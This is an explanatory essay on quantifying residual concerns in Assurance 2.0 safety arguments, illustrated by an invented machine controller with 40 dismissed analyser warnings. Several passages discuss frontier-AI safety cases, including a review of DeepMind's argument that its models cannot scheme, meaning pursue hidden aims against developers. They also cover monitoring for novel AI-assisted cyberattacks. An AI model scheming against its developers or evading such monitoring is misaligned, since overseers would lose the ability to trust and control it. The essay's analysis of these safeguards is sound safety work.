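# Putting a number on residual concerns in an assurance argument

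## Assurance arguments and the concerns that remain in them

An assurance argument is a structured argument from evidence about a system to a claim about it, usually that the system is safe or secure. Engineers write these arguments for aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems whose failure could kill people, and assessors read them before deciding whether the system may go into service. By then the argument usually still contains a few known concerns, which are things that could be wrong but that the engineers have decided to accept.

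In an invented example, a company has written the software for a controller, the part of a machine that reads its sensors and drives its motors. Before release, the company runs a static analyser, a program that inspects other programs without running them. This one checks for runtime exceptions, which are errors such as division by zero that can stop a program while it is running. The analyser proves most of the code free of these errors but cannot rule them out in 40 places, and it prints a warning for each. A human reviewer examines the 40 warnings and dismisses them all as false alarms.

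The reviewer may well be right. To avoid missing real defects, analysers work with a cautious approximation of what the code can do, so many of their warnings are false. *Mitigating False Positive Static Analysis Warnings* cites an estimate of 30 to 100%. But Vassallo et al. (2020), in *How developers engage with static analysis tools in different contexts*, describe finding defects by code review as very error-prone. Paul Anderson, in an email quoted in *two models of developer response to false positive warnings* (2010), thought that someone who has seen many false warnings is more likely to dismiss a real one.

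The remaining concern is that at least one of the 40 warnings was correct, that the fault is still in the code, and that some input will one day trigger it. There is no evidence of such a fault, but nobody has ruled it out.

### The parts of the argument

Critical systems like the controller cannot be tested for long enough to show that they fail rarely enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the example of commercial aircraft, where catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion hours of flight. Showing that by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Regulators certify aircraft anyway because they have other reasons to believe that the software contains few critical faults or none. An assurance argument sets out those reasons so that others can challenge them.

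Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, proposed a strict way of writing these arguments in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It is far from standard practice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) ranks it among the most developed ways to put numbers on confidence, but reports that at most two of 19 practitioners in one study named it as a way of gaining confidence. Two rival numerical methods were named no more often.

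In this style, the argument for the controller might have three steps.

| Step | Starts from | Concludes | Sideclaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The analyser's report and the reviewer's notes | The analyser proved the code free of runtime exceptions except at 40 places, and the reviewer dismissed the warning at each of them | The report and notes concern the version of the code that will ship |
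| 2 | The conclusion of step 1 | The code raises no runtime exceptions | The analyser covers every kind of runtime exception that the programming language allows |
| 3 | The conclusion of step 2, and a similar claim for every other hazard | The controller is safe | The list of hazards is complete and takes account of combinations |

Each conclusion is a claim, a statement that is either true or false. "The controller is safe" is the top claim. Within a step, the conclusion is the parent claim and the claims supporting it are its subclaims. The argument's starting points, such as the analyser's report, are its leaves.

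A sideclaim states the conditions under which the step's reasoning holds. Logically it is another premise, because the subclaims and the sideclaim together must imply the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, keep it separate because a step is often weakest there, and people examine a condition more closely when it is written down.

The table omits the narrative justification for each step, a prose explanation of why the parent claim follows. These justifications are most of what makes the argument persuasive. For step 2, the justification would have to explain how the analyser works, why the absence of a warning about a piece of code can be trusted, who reviewed the 40 warnings, and on what grounds they dismissed them. A justification can cite an established theory instead of building a new one. Only a person can judge whether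 a justification is good, though software can check that the boxes of the argument fit together.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that if the premises are true, the parent claim must be true. They want this because a step that only makes its conclusion likely leaves some worry unnamed. Step 2 as written is not deductive, because a reviewer could dismiss 40 warnings without all 40 being false. Adding "and the reviewer was right every time" to the sideclaim would fix the logic, but somebody would then have to support that sideclaim, which is open to the same worry.

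Steps 1 and 2 could have been a single step from the report to "no runtime exceptions". Assurance 2.0 splits them to separate what the evidence measures from what people take it to show. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engine. The counts covered only aircraft that came back, and most of those hit in the engine had not. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the areas with fewer holes, although the counts seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. In the controller's case, the measured fact is that a reviewer dismissed 40 warnings, and the inference is that the code has no faults at those places.

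### Defeaters and what becomes of them

A reader who finds a weakness in the argument can attach a defeater to it, which is a recorded reason why a claim, a reasoning step or an item of evidence may be wrong. Against step 2, a sceptical colleague might write "at least one of the 40 dismissed warnings marks a real fault". *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares defeaters to hazards. Engineers should search an argument for defeaters as energetically as they search a system for hazards, because people building a case for their own product tend to see only what supports it.

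Until someone deals with an open defeater, the claim it applies to counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above that one, up to the top. There are three ways to deal with a defeater. Suppose one of the 40 warnings concerns division by a number that comes from a sensor, and the defeater is that this number could be zero.

- The team can refute the defeater. A more powerful analyser might prove that the number can never be zero, and the defeater then stays in the file as a comment, for the next person who has the same thought.
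- The team can change the system or the argument so that the defeater no longer applies. Here a programmer could add a line that checks for zero before dividing.
- The team can accept the defeater. They know about it, they leave the code and the argument as they are, and they record that decision. The defeater is now a residual concern.

Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues give, assessors treat an accepted residual concern as false, exactly as if somebody had refuted it. In fact, somebody has only judged that the concern does not matter enough to hold up the argument, and everything above it then rests on that judgment.

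A team that accepts a residual concern must therefore justify doing so. Bloomfield and Rushby require the team to show that the risk from each residual concern lies below a threshold, and they sort concerns into four classes for this purpose. *Defeater Cards*, a proposal for documenting defeaters in a fixed format, also calls for a written rationale. It describes the rationale as especially critical when someone dismisses a defeater, because reviewers otherwise have no reasoning to audit.

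### Soundness, and why it is not certainty

Once every defeater has been refuted, removed or accepted, the assessors can judge whether the argument is sound. In a sound argument, each step uses exactly the claim that the step below it delivers, and the premises are true. For a reasoning step, the assessors read the narrative justification and decide whether they believe it. For evidence, they also assess its weight.

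One measure of weight comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here C is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(E | C) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. For the reviewer's part of the evidence, the formula compares how likely the reviewer would be to dismiss all 40 warnings if the code had no faults with how likely that would be if it had one. A careless reviewer would dismiss them all in both cases, so the ratio would be 1, its logarithm would be 0, and the review would add no support for the claim, however tidy the notes were. Assessors need not put figures into the formula, because Bloomfield and Rushby also accept an informal comparison.

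Since these premises concern the real world and not mathematics, "true" can only mean that competent people have good reasons to accept them. Rushby uses an old philosophical puzzle to examine how good those reasons must be. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has a reason for her belief, but it is true only by luck. The controller's reviewer could similarly dismiss a warning because "this sensor never reports zero", when it does and a check elsewhere in the code happens to catch it. The warning is a false alarm, but not for the reviewer's reason, and if a later release drops the check, the fault becomes real.

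To guard against this, Rushby adopts the standard of indefeasibility in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020). A justification is indefeasible when no credible new information would change the judgment. Alice's justification fails this standard because a look at a second clock within the next few minutes would undermine it.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow concerns to remain in an indefeasible argument, provided that people know about them, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about each. Indefeasibility therefore does not require certainty, which would be unattainable. An argument stops being indefeasible if it contains concerns that nobody has noticed, or that somebody noticed but never settled. So the argument for the controller can contain 40 dismissed warnings and still pass, if the team has good grounds for thinking that the warnings will not change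 the decision to release the controller. The same argument would fail if nobody had realised that step 2 depends on the reviewer.

### Confidence as a number

Soundness is a yes-or-no judgment, and people often want something finer. If a team replaces demanding tests with easier ones, the argument may remain sound, but its readers will believe the top claim a little less. Confidence is the measure of that belief: the assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Doubt is what remains:

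doubt(X) = 1 − confidence(X)

Someone who is 95% confident that a program has no critical faults has a doubt of 5%. The program either has a critical fault or does not, and these percentages measure how strongly the person believes each possibility, not how many such programs have faults. Bloomfield and Rushby make this more exact by imagining all the scenarios that fit what the assessor knows. The assessor divides a total probability of 1 among them. Confidence in a claim is the total probability of the scenarios in which it is true, and doubt is the total probability of the rest.

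Such numbers are subjective, but they can still be useful. With no other evidence, n hours of testing without a failure justify only about a 50% chance of another n hours without one. Bloomfield and Rushby use a result from conservative Bayesian statistics to show how prior confidence changes this. If an assessor already has 95% confidence that the system has no critical faults, then after the same n hours the assessor can expect that it will probably run for another 10 × n hours without a critical failure. In their scheme, the 95% confidence comes from the assurance argument.

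Two kinds of uncertainty contribute to doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail on a mission or how many heads will come up in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the world, such as whether the coin is fair. Residual concerns can come from both. Engineers may design a system to survive one failed sensor because in their experience this is enough, but a second sensor may still fail. The uncertainty about the 40 warnings is mainly epistemic. The code already determines whether the reviewer was right, and more work could establish it. But if one warning is real, there is also aleatoric uncertainty about whether an input that triggers the fault will occur in service, which rereading the code cannot resolve.

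Probabilities can also enter an argument in two places that are easy to confuse. The top claim may itself contain one, for example "the system fails on fewer than one in a million demands". The evidence and steps below it must then also use failure rates, and the steps cite theories for deriving one rate from another. Bloomfield and Rushby call this internal assessment. In external assessment, an assessor outside the argument states how confident they are that a claim is true. The claim may contain no probability, like "the code raises no runtime exceptions", or it may contain a failure rate, as when an assessor is 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The number for a residual concern is external because it expresses an assessor's belief about the concern, not a measured property of the controller.

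### Numbers come last

Assurance 2.0 uses these external numbers only at the end. People first challenge the argument with defeaters and settle each one, then judge whether what is left is sound, and only then calculate. The 2025 report's introduction puts logical scrutiny before the defeaters, while its conclusion puts it after. The order matters little, because anyone who finds a step unsound records the objection as a defeater anyway. Assessors may re-examine the logic if a figure surprises them, but a high figure cannot make up for an unsound argument.

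Assessors check that the argument is sound before calculating confidence because methods for calculating it have a bad track record. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found that all of them could produce implausible results. In one example, the claim that a system is safe depends on a list of hazards. When they cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 90% to 86.4%. Someone who is nearly sure that the list has gaps should not be 86% confident in a claim that depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their assessors would have rejected the argument as unsound before anyone calculated confidence. That seems right for an error this large, but it depends heavily on the earlier stages being done properly.

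*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that its AI models cannot yet scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims against their developers. DeepMind had listed defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, and maintained that the argument would nevertheless hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that DeepMind regarded these defeaters as acceptable residual risks, but they found no estimate of the risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. They did not assess confidence in the argument because they thought this is normally most useful once an argument is sound and its defeaters have been addressed.

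The word "doubt" can mislead readers of this literature. Until recently, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote of "residual doubts" where they now prefer "residual concerns". In their 2024 paper, they had to warn readers that "doubt" meant one minus confidence in one section and general disquiet in the next. In the report on defeaters from the same year, it meant a defeater that nobody had investigated yet. They explain in a footnote to the 2025 report that they changed the term because they want to keep "doubt" for the number once probabilities are involved. The old phrase still appears in places, even in that report. The distinction matters because a residual concern is a statement, such as "at least one of the 40 dismissed warnings marks a real fault", and one can accept it into an argument without saying how much doubt it brings.

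## Deciding whether a concern may remain, and whether to number it

Bloomfield and Rushby admit in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that treating accepted concerns as false has an odd result: they become confident that a system has no faults by ignoring the concerns that might expose some. They justify this by arguing that the risk from those concerns is insignificant, which the threshold test is meant to check.

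As Bloomfield and Rushby worded the test in 2025, the team must show, for each residual concern, that the likelihood of having wrongly judged it residual, combined with its worst possible consequences, is below the threshold for concern. In the controller's case, the team has judged wrongly if one of the 40 dismissed warnings marks a fault that matters in service. The worst consequence might be that the program stops while a motor is running and the motor injures someone. The team could not rely on the fact that most exceptions only cause a restart, because the test uses the worst case.

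Applying this test requires knowing where the threshold lies and what counts as harm. Bloomfield and Rushby usually judge the threshold qualitatively and give no figure for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) does give a figure, for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. It defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Its top claim is that three months' use of the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm. The paper's list of open defeaters includes the objection that the 1 in 10,000 figure was not derived from anything.

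The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument had a worse problem, because DeepMind had not defined the "severe harm" it was ruling out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* supplies its own definition, which starts at losses of $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The robot maker's scale could easily rule out a concern that this definition would allow.

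Ideally, the team would trace each concern to the faults it might hide and the failures those faults might cause, and estimate how frequent and severe those failures would be. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is feasible for something like sensor failures, which have a track record. They are less hopeful about dismissed warnings, because it is very hard to say what an unidentified fault would do. For those, the team may have nothing better than statistics on how often human reviewers get such decisions wrong. The team needs good grounds for thinking that the risk is well below the threshold, but not an exact figure, and for now Bloomfield and Rushby would leave that judgment to expert review.

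### The four classes

The result of the test is one of four labels.

| Class | Meaning | Bloomfield and Rushby's example | May it remain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | A single concern exceeds the threshold | – | No; the team must eliminate it or reduce its risk |
| Minor | A single concern is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Proof obligations that the analyser cannot decide and people review | Only if the group is manageable |
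| Manageable | A group of minor concerns is below the threshold in number and combined severity | 10 such proof obligations might be acceptable, but not 100 | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many similar concerns together are below the threshold | Style warnings from an analyser, depending on local policy | Yes |

A proof obligation is a condition that the analyser has to prove to rule out an error, so each of the controller's 40 warnings marks one it could not prove. "Manageable" describes a group of concerns and "minor" a single concern, so the 2022 report describes three levels plus one.

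Minor concerns differ from negligible ones in that their risks build up. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with two ways a self-driving car's vision system might fail. It may misread several kinds of scene that are each rare but together cause frequent failures. If it instead misreads single frames but gets the frames before and after right, the errors hardly matter, however many there are.

A real runtime exception can stop the controller, so the 40 warnings, unlike style warnings, are minor at best. Whether each one is minor or significant depends on the machine and on the review. If a separate circuit cuts power to the motors whenever the program stops, one wrong dismissal probably means a halted machine. If there is no such circuit, and the reviewer's notes give no reason for dismissing a warning about the motor routine, that single warning is significant and the team has to go back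 to it.

If the team can defend "minor" for all 40 warnings, it then has to decide whether the group is manageable. Forty falls between 10 and 100, but those figures are only illustrative, and the team still has to look at the warnings themselves. Forty in a logging routine may pose less risk than five in the code that limits motor speed. If the team cannot show that the group is below the threshold, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a better theorem prover, which would leave fewer warnings to review, or a second, different method of analysis. The example continues on the assumption that the team does show it, so the 40 warnings are minor but manageable.

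The outcome should be the same whether the team records one concern ("at least one of the 40 warnings marks a real fault") or 40 separate ones. But the 40 concerns can each pass the test easily even if the combined concern would not, so somebody has to remember to assess them as a group. A team that wanted an easy pass would split its concerns finely and skip the group assessment.

A similar gap remains between groups, because the definitions compare each group of similar concerns with the threshold but no step adds the groups together. A controller's dismissed warnings, untraced requirements and rare sensor failures could each be manageable and still add up to too much risk. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a safety argument that guards against this with a separate claim that the combined risk is acceptable. An Assurance 2.0 argument could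 use the same claim for its residual concerns.

### Where concerns enter the argument

The four classes measure how much a concern matters. The 2022 report also sorts concerns by the part of the argument they affect, and this limits which ones a team may keep.

If the argument for a claim C is deductive, valid and sound, then C is true. So C can be false only if one of those conditions fails. Software can check validity, which here means that the parts of the argument connect properly, so Bloomfield and Rushby set the chance of an invalid argument to zero. That leaves

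P(not C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

where each term on the right is the probability that concerns of that kind are true. The sum is an upper limit because it counts any overlap more than once. (Their own derivation is longer and sometimes writes a joint probability where a conditional one belongs, but the inequality holds.) It also assumes that the team has identified every concern.

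A deductiveness doubt is a worry that the premises of a step, even if true, leave something out. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that is designed to survive two faults but might encounter a third. The team could assume "there will be no more than two faults" and give that assumption a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to attach a defeater to the step and accept it as residual, because readers can then see that the step has a gap.

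An evidential doubt concerns a whole type of evidence, and dismissed warnings are one example. Recording such a doubt once, as a residual concern, keeps it visible. If assessors instead slightly reduced their confidence in each item that depends on human review, each deduction would be small and nobody would notice the total. In the controller's argument, the doubt about dismissed warnings also appears as a gap in the logic of step 2, so it could carry either label, provided nobody counts it twice.

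An interior doubt arises when a step is logically in order but may not fit the system. Suppose the analyser's guarantee holds only for programs that do one thing at a time, and the controller's program does several. If the written justification merely fails to explain why the guarantee still applies, the team should rewrite it, though in some circumstances it may accept the weakness as residual. If somebody suspects that the guarantee does not apply, Bloomfield and Rushby say the team must investigate and may not accept the concern, because the consequences could be serious.

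*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tentatively adds a fourth kind, contextual doubt, for outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer does not control. For example, a factory might install the controller in a hotter room than anyone planned for, or attackers might acquire new tools. Contextual doubt does not seem to need a fourth term in the inequality, because if outside conditions differ from what the argument assumes, then a premise is false or a condition is missing, and the existing terms cover both. The label is still useful because it identifies concerns that can grow after release, when the team has stopped looking at the argument. *Defeater Cards* includes a field for the assumptions behind each defeater, so that reviewers know to reassess it when circumstances change.

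### Ignoring a concern or giving it a number

Once a concern has passed the test, the assessors can leave it out of the confidence calculation or give it a number. Bloomfield and Rushby gradually came to offer this choice.

In the 2022 report, as revised in May 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby ignored residual concerns both when judging soundness and when calculating confidence. A team using Clarissa/ASCE, a software tool for building these arguments, could explore a concern's effect by manually adjusting the confidence in the affected claim. The concern itself had no number. The team could leave the claim's figure alone, set it to zero or choose something in between, and the tool would colour the claims above accordingly. Bloomfield and Rushby attached little significance to the values and valued the coloured picture more. In *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, Bloomfield (2024)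 told a panel, also in May 2024, that the purpose of such calculations was to explore tradeoffs, not to deliver a verdict.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that how to assign probabilities to residual doubts is "a delicate choice". Developers can ignore a doubt that is truly residual, or estimate a probability for it for use in exploration and analysis. Yet two sections later, they write that both the soundness judgment and the confidence assessment ignore residual doubts.

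By December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby had dropped confidence from that sentence, so assessors now ignore residual concerns as a rule only when judging soundness. For the confidence calculation, they have two options. They may ignore a concern because the classification has already ensured that it is negligible, or they may state how confident they are that it will have no impact, justify the figure in writing, and carry it up the argument as they would for any other leaf. The second option attaches the number to the concern itself, so a reader can find it and disagree with it.

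Once a team has shown that a concern is negligible, it has good reasons to ignore the concern rather than put a number on it. A number adds work, may change nothing, and can look more precise than the knowledge behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious worries about its O-ring seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk figures that left too much out. Goemans and colleagues similarly decline to set a numerical threshold for AI risk because it would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet deliver. Numbers can also discourage candour, because a team that lists its concerns will look worse than one that keeps quiet if every numbered concern lowers the final figure.

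The main argument for numbering a concern is that ignoring it has the same effect on the calculated confidence as assigning it a zero chance of any impact, which the team has not shown to be justified. People who have to give numbers also find out whether they agree. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite as an example of the harm vague words can do. Similarly, two engineers might both call the 40 warnings manageable when one means a 1% chance of trouble and the other means 15%. With numbers, the team can also ask whether a better analyser would add enough confidence to justify its price.

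Bloomfield and Rushby give no rule for deciding which concerns to number. A sensible rule would be to ignore negligible concerns and number those that are minor but manageable. Any realistic figure for the style warnings would be too close to certainty to affect a decision. But the verdict on the 40 warnings depends on how many there are and how good the reviewer was, and either could change with the next release.

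### Why a number cannot rescue a significant concern

If a concern has failed the test, the rules do not allow assessors to use the second option by giving it a low number and accepting slightly lower final confidence. A significant concern is still an open defeater, so the argument is not yet sound and assessors should not calculate confidence in it.

The threshold is for risk, which includes severity, but the number is only a probability. Being 99% confident that a fault will have no impact is reassuring if the impact would be a restart, but much less so if it would be a death.

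*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used language models as a simulated expert panel to estimate how likely each of eight unaddressed defeaters, or objections to a safety argument, was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and the eighth was 19%. The paper treats many of these objections as possibly significant and expects developers to do more work on them. That is the right response, because a 71% chance that new cyber risks outpace monitoring is too high to include in a calculation without further work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also states that nobody can accept residual risks while a case has unmitigated defeaters. It advises reviewers to form their own view of the remaining risk before they read the developer's.

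If an assessor tries to number a supposedly manageable concern and cannot honestly go above 60%, the team has probably misclassified it and should reopen it as a defeater.

### Hazards that nobody can describe yet

The acceptance test works only if somebody can say what might go wrong. Goemans and colleagues' template includes a case where nobody can. It concerns cyberattacks that an AI system might assist, which they divide into conventional and novel ones. A developer can list the conventional attacks and test whether the system helps with them. Novel attacks resemble nothing known, so the developer may have nothing to test in advance, and they propose watching for these attacks after release. The developer then needs evidence that its monitoring is adequate and that it will revise the safety argument and respond effectively when a new risk appears.

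*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* assigns one day to detecting a novel attack, five to revising the argument and one to taking the system offline. It then supposes one remaining concern, that monitoring would eventually detect the attack but might take more than a day. To accept this concern, the developer must estimate how likely a novel attack is to go unnoticed for more than a day, and how much harm it would do. The developer chose monitoring because nobody could describe these attacks beforehand, which makes both estimates difficult. The paper expects the same difficulty for other kinds of harm from frontier AI, because developers will often rely on monitoring to catch surprises.

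The paper suggests a solution in one sentence but doesn't develop it: put more emphasis on resilience, and argue that the resilience is sufficient. Resilience here means limiting the harm, or recovering from it, whatever the cause.

This can work when all the harm has to pass through something the team controls. In the robot maker's case, Barrett and colleagues rely partly on physical controls on the robot, which are meant to prevent injury even if bad code reaches it. They have not yet gathered the evidence that these controls work, but engineers know how to gather it. Similarly, the circuit that cuts power to the controller's motors limits the damage from any runtime exception that stops the program, so the team does not need to know which of the 40 warnings was real.

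Cyberattacks have no such bottleneck. They harm hospitals, banks and power companies, whose backups an AI developer does not run and cannot vouch for. Taking the AI system offline does not undo an attack that has already happened. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take an openly released model offline, because other people have copies. Resilience therefore looks weakest against cyberattacks, the case for which the paper suggests it.

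Gradual release seems more promising, though it is not a complete answer either. Barrett and colleagues distinguish four situations by whether the system can be tested directly, can be tested only in part, does not exist yet but is of a familiar kind, or is unprecedented. For an unprecedented system such as a superintelligence, they suspect that nobody could dismiss all the significant defeaters, so there would be no acceptable set of residual concerns to assess. They advise designing the decision so that the system becomes at least partly testable, for example by deploying it in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach for aircraft, in which the first assurance need only cover a few aircraft for a few months, and experience with those supports the next stage. A small release also limits how many people a faulty product can harm at first. It gives less protection against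 cyberattacks, since one capable user may be enough to carry one out.

The concern about slow monitoring fails the acceptance test until something limits the harm, because the developer has to show that the risk is below the threshold. An assessor could still write "90% confident of no impact" next to the concern, but would have no description of the hazard to base the 90% on.

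## Defining "no impact" and allowing for severity and repetition

A figure such as "90% confident of no impact" means little unless "impact" is defined. Bloomfield and Rushby do not define it, and they describe the number in two ways. When they introduce the method in the 2025 report, they describe it as the assessor's confidence that the concern "will have no impact". In the conclusion, they describe it as confidence that the concern is truly residual, meaning that it poses only negligible risk.

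The first description is a prediction about an event, and the second is a judgment about the size of a risk. The two give similar figures for many concerns, but not for all. Suppose the controller's clock loses a second every month, which makes the times in the maintenance log slightly wrong but hurts nobody. The first description, read literally, gives a confidence of 0, because the slow clock is certain to have an effect. The second gives 1, because the risk is negligible.

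The figures can also differ in the other direction. Suppose long experience shows that one sensor has a 1% chance each year of failing in a way that kills somebody. Confidence of no impact this year is 0.99, but confidence that the risk is negligible is 0, because the assessor knows that it is far from negligible. Nobody could tell from the 0.99 alone that such a concern would be significant and could not stay in the argument.

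Under the second description, an assessor who knows the risk exactly can only answer 0 or 1. A figure in between means the assessor is unsure how large the risk is. Someone who is 98% confident that a risk is negligible has not said whether the risk in the other 2% of cases is slightly too high or enormous.

The first description is the right one for a calculation, provided that "impact" means making the affected claim false. Confidence in a claim is the total probability of the scenarios in which it is true, so a number that contributes to it must be the probability that the concern does not make the claim false. This definition also gives sensible scores for the slow clock. The clock scores 1 for the claim "the controller is safe" because it does not make that claim false, and 0 for "the maintenance log is accurate to the second" because it does.

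### Event, period and affected claim

Next to the number, a team should write down the event that would count as an impact, the period the number covers, and the claim the event would make false. Bloomfield and Rushby ask only that the accompanying narrative consider the likelihood of harm, its maximum severity and the number of instances. But two assessors cannot usefully compare their likelihoods if they have different events or periods in mind.

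For the controller's 40 dismissed warnings, the entry might look like this:

- **Event:** a runtime exception occurs at one of the 40 places.
- **Period:** the first year of service, counting every machine that uses the controller.
- **Affected claim:** the conclusion of step 2, reworded as "the code raises no runtime exceptions in its first year of service".

The rewording can change the confidence figure substantially. Read strictly, the original claim, "the code raises no runtime exceptions", is false if the code contains a fault that some input could trigger, even if no such input ever arrives. Suppose the reviewer wrongly dismisses 0.5% of warnings, and a fault missed in this way has a 10% chance of causing an exception in the first year. Over 40 warnings, confidence is about 0.82 in the original claim, which depends only on the 0.5%, and about 0.98 in the reworded claim, which depends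 on both figures. An assessor who attached the 0.98 to the original claim would understate the doubt by a factor of nine.

The length of the period can change the answer almost as much. If missed faults cause exceptions at a steady rate, a 10% chance in one year becomes 65% over ten years, and the doubt for the 40 warnings rises from 2% to about 12%. The true ten-year figure is probably lower, because easily triggered faults tend to show up early, leaving those that are rarely triggered. Still, the assessor should revise a first-year estimate if the company extends the controller's service life.

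Commercial aviation has a good definition that covers both severity and repetition. Bloomfield and Rushby explained in 2024 that the familiar limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from a requirement stated in words, that no such failure should be expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. That life amounts to between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives the billion hours. "Catastrophic" means a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A company that used the same figure for a controller on a dozen machines would be basing its limit on the operating hours of a whole aircraft fleet.

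### Ways to include severity

The number is only a probability, so a status light that may go out and a brake that may fail can both score 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby give no rule for reflecting the difference in severity.

If an assessor lowers the number to account for severity, for example by writing 0.9 instead of 0.99 because the brake is dangerous, the result is no longer a probability. Nobody can check it against the brake's failure record, and the next assessor cannot tell how much of the missing 0.1 is likelihood and how much is worry. There are better ways to account for severity, and they suit different concerns.

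#### A severity threshold in the definition of impact

The team can decide that only harm above a certain level, such as an injury or a stoppage of more than four hours, counts as an impact. The number is then the probability that no such harm occurs. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2020 that confidence in a claim should stay the same if the impact of the remaining defeaters is below some threshold.

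This approach keeps one number per concern, and it works best when the claim contains the same threshold. The robot maker's top claim does, because it rules out a defined level of unacceptable harm. The drawback is that all events that meet the threshold count equally. If the threshold is one injury, an event that injures one person and an event that kills fifty each count as one impact.

#### One number for each severity band

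The team can instead divide outcomes into severity bands and estimate a probability for each. Aircraft certification works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), its guidance on system safety, describes techniques for showing that more severe failure conditions are acceptably less probable. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives figures from the European rules for aircraft that take off vertically. A minor failure may have a probability of up to one in a thousand per flight hour, while the limit for catastrophic failures in the stricter category is one in a billion, a million times lower.

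An invented concern about the controller's cooling fan shows what bands can reveal.

| Outcome in the first year, or something worse | Highest acceptable chance | Estimated chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine stops | 5% | 3% |
| A motor burns out | 1% | 0.1% |
| Somebody suffers a burn | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The concern passes in the first two bands and fails in the third by a factor of ten. An assessor who wrote only "97% confident of no impact" would have missed the failure. Without the words "or something worse", an injury would not count as a stoppage, and the team could lower the figure in one band by moving events to another.

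Severity bands take more work because Bloomfield and Rushby's method calculates one confidence for each claim, so three bands need three claims or three separate calculations. The most severe band also has the least evidence. A reviewer's track record may support an estimate of 3%, but hardly one of 1 in 100,000.

#### A risk bound in the claim

The remaining option is to put both the severity and its probability into the claim. The claim might be "the chance that the fan injures somebody in the first year is below 1 in 100,000", and the assessor might be 95% confident in it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this for top claims that need a probability. It also makes the second description of the number, "confident that the risk is negligible", precise by replacing "negligible" with a figure.

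Since the evidence below such a claim must also use rates, this option suits a fan with years of failure data much better than it suits dismissed warnings. There is also a trap in the 5% that is left over. Bloomfield and Rushby include a formula, which they take from the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on software in nuclear plants, for combining the risk when an argument is right with the risk when it is wrong:

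R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

They apply it to a whole assurance argument, where P(ok) is the confidence that the argument is correct, but it works equally well for a single bound. Suppose the chance of an injury is 1 in 100,000 if the bound holds and 1 in 100 if it does not. With 95% confidence in the bound, the overall chance is

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% of cases in which the bound is wrong. A reader who remembered only the 1 in 100,000 would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50. So an assessor who states a bound should also say how bad things could be if it fails.

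#### Choosing between them

A severity threshold is enough for most residual concerns, because it is the simplest option and gives a number that fits the rest of the method. Bands are worth the extra work when one concern can lead to outcomes as different as a stopped machine and a burn. A risk bound makes sense when the claims above the concern already contain failure rates.

The simplest threshold is enough for the 40 warnings. The reworded claim in step 2 rules out every runtime exception, so any exception counts as an impact, however mild. Step 3 deals with what an exception can do to the machine and whether the separate circuit then cuts power to the motors, so a 2% doubt about step 2 does not mean a 2% chance of an injury.

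### Harms that add up

A severity threshold can hide the harm from repeated minor events. Suppose the team counts a stoppage as an impact only if it lasts four hours or more, and a loose connector makes the machine restart 30 times a year, stopping it for 20 minutes each time. The assessor can be almost certain of no impact, even though the factory loses ten hours a year.

For a single concern, applying the threshold to the total solves the problem. The event becomes "stoppages from the loose connector add up to four hours or more in the year", and confidence that it will not happen drops to almost zero.

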